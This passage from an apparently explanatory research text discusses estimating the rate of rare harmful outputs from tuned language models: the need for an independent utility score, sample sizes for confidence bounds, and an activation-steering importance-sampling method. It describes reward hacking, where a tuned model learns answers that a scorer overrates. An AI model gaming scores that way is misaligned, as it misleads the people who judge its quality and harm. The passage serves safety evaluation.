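The utility function U must be independent of the reward used in tuning. Otherwise the tuned model may already have learned to produce answers that U overrates, and a high score would be weak evidence of quality. Strong selection on an imperfect score can also lower true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds this problem in a broad class of selection methods besides best-of-N. The people who judge quality and harm should therefore not rely on U.

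Estimating C would be the hardest part. Researchers would need about 30 million samples with no harmful answers to show with 95% confidence that such answers are rarer than one in 10 million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard confidence intervals also give a lower limit of zero until a harmful answer appears.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampling from the altered version, and correcting for the change. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 in the altered model and 1 in 100,000 in the original, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Estimates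 of much smaller probabilities haven't been checked against ordinary sampling, and the method can miss kinds of harm that the altered model doesn't produce or the judge doesn't detect.

Researchers should then run the quantilizer at several values of q and record how often its picks are good or harmful. If the tuned model has a lower C/g than the base model but more of its picks are harmful, tuning has mainly removed harmful answers that ranked too low on U to be picked anyway.
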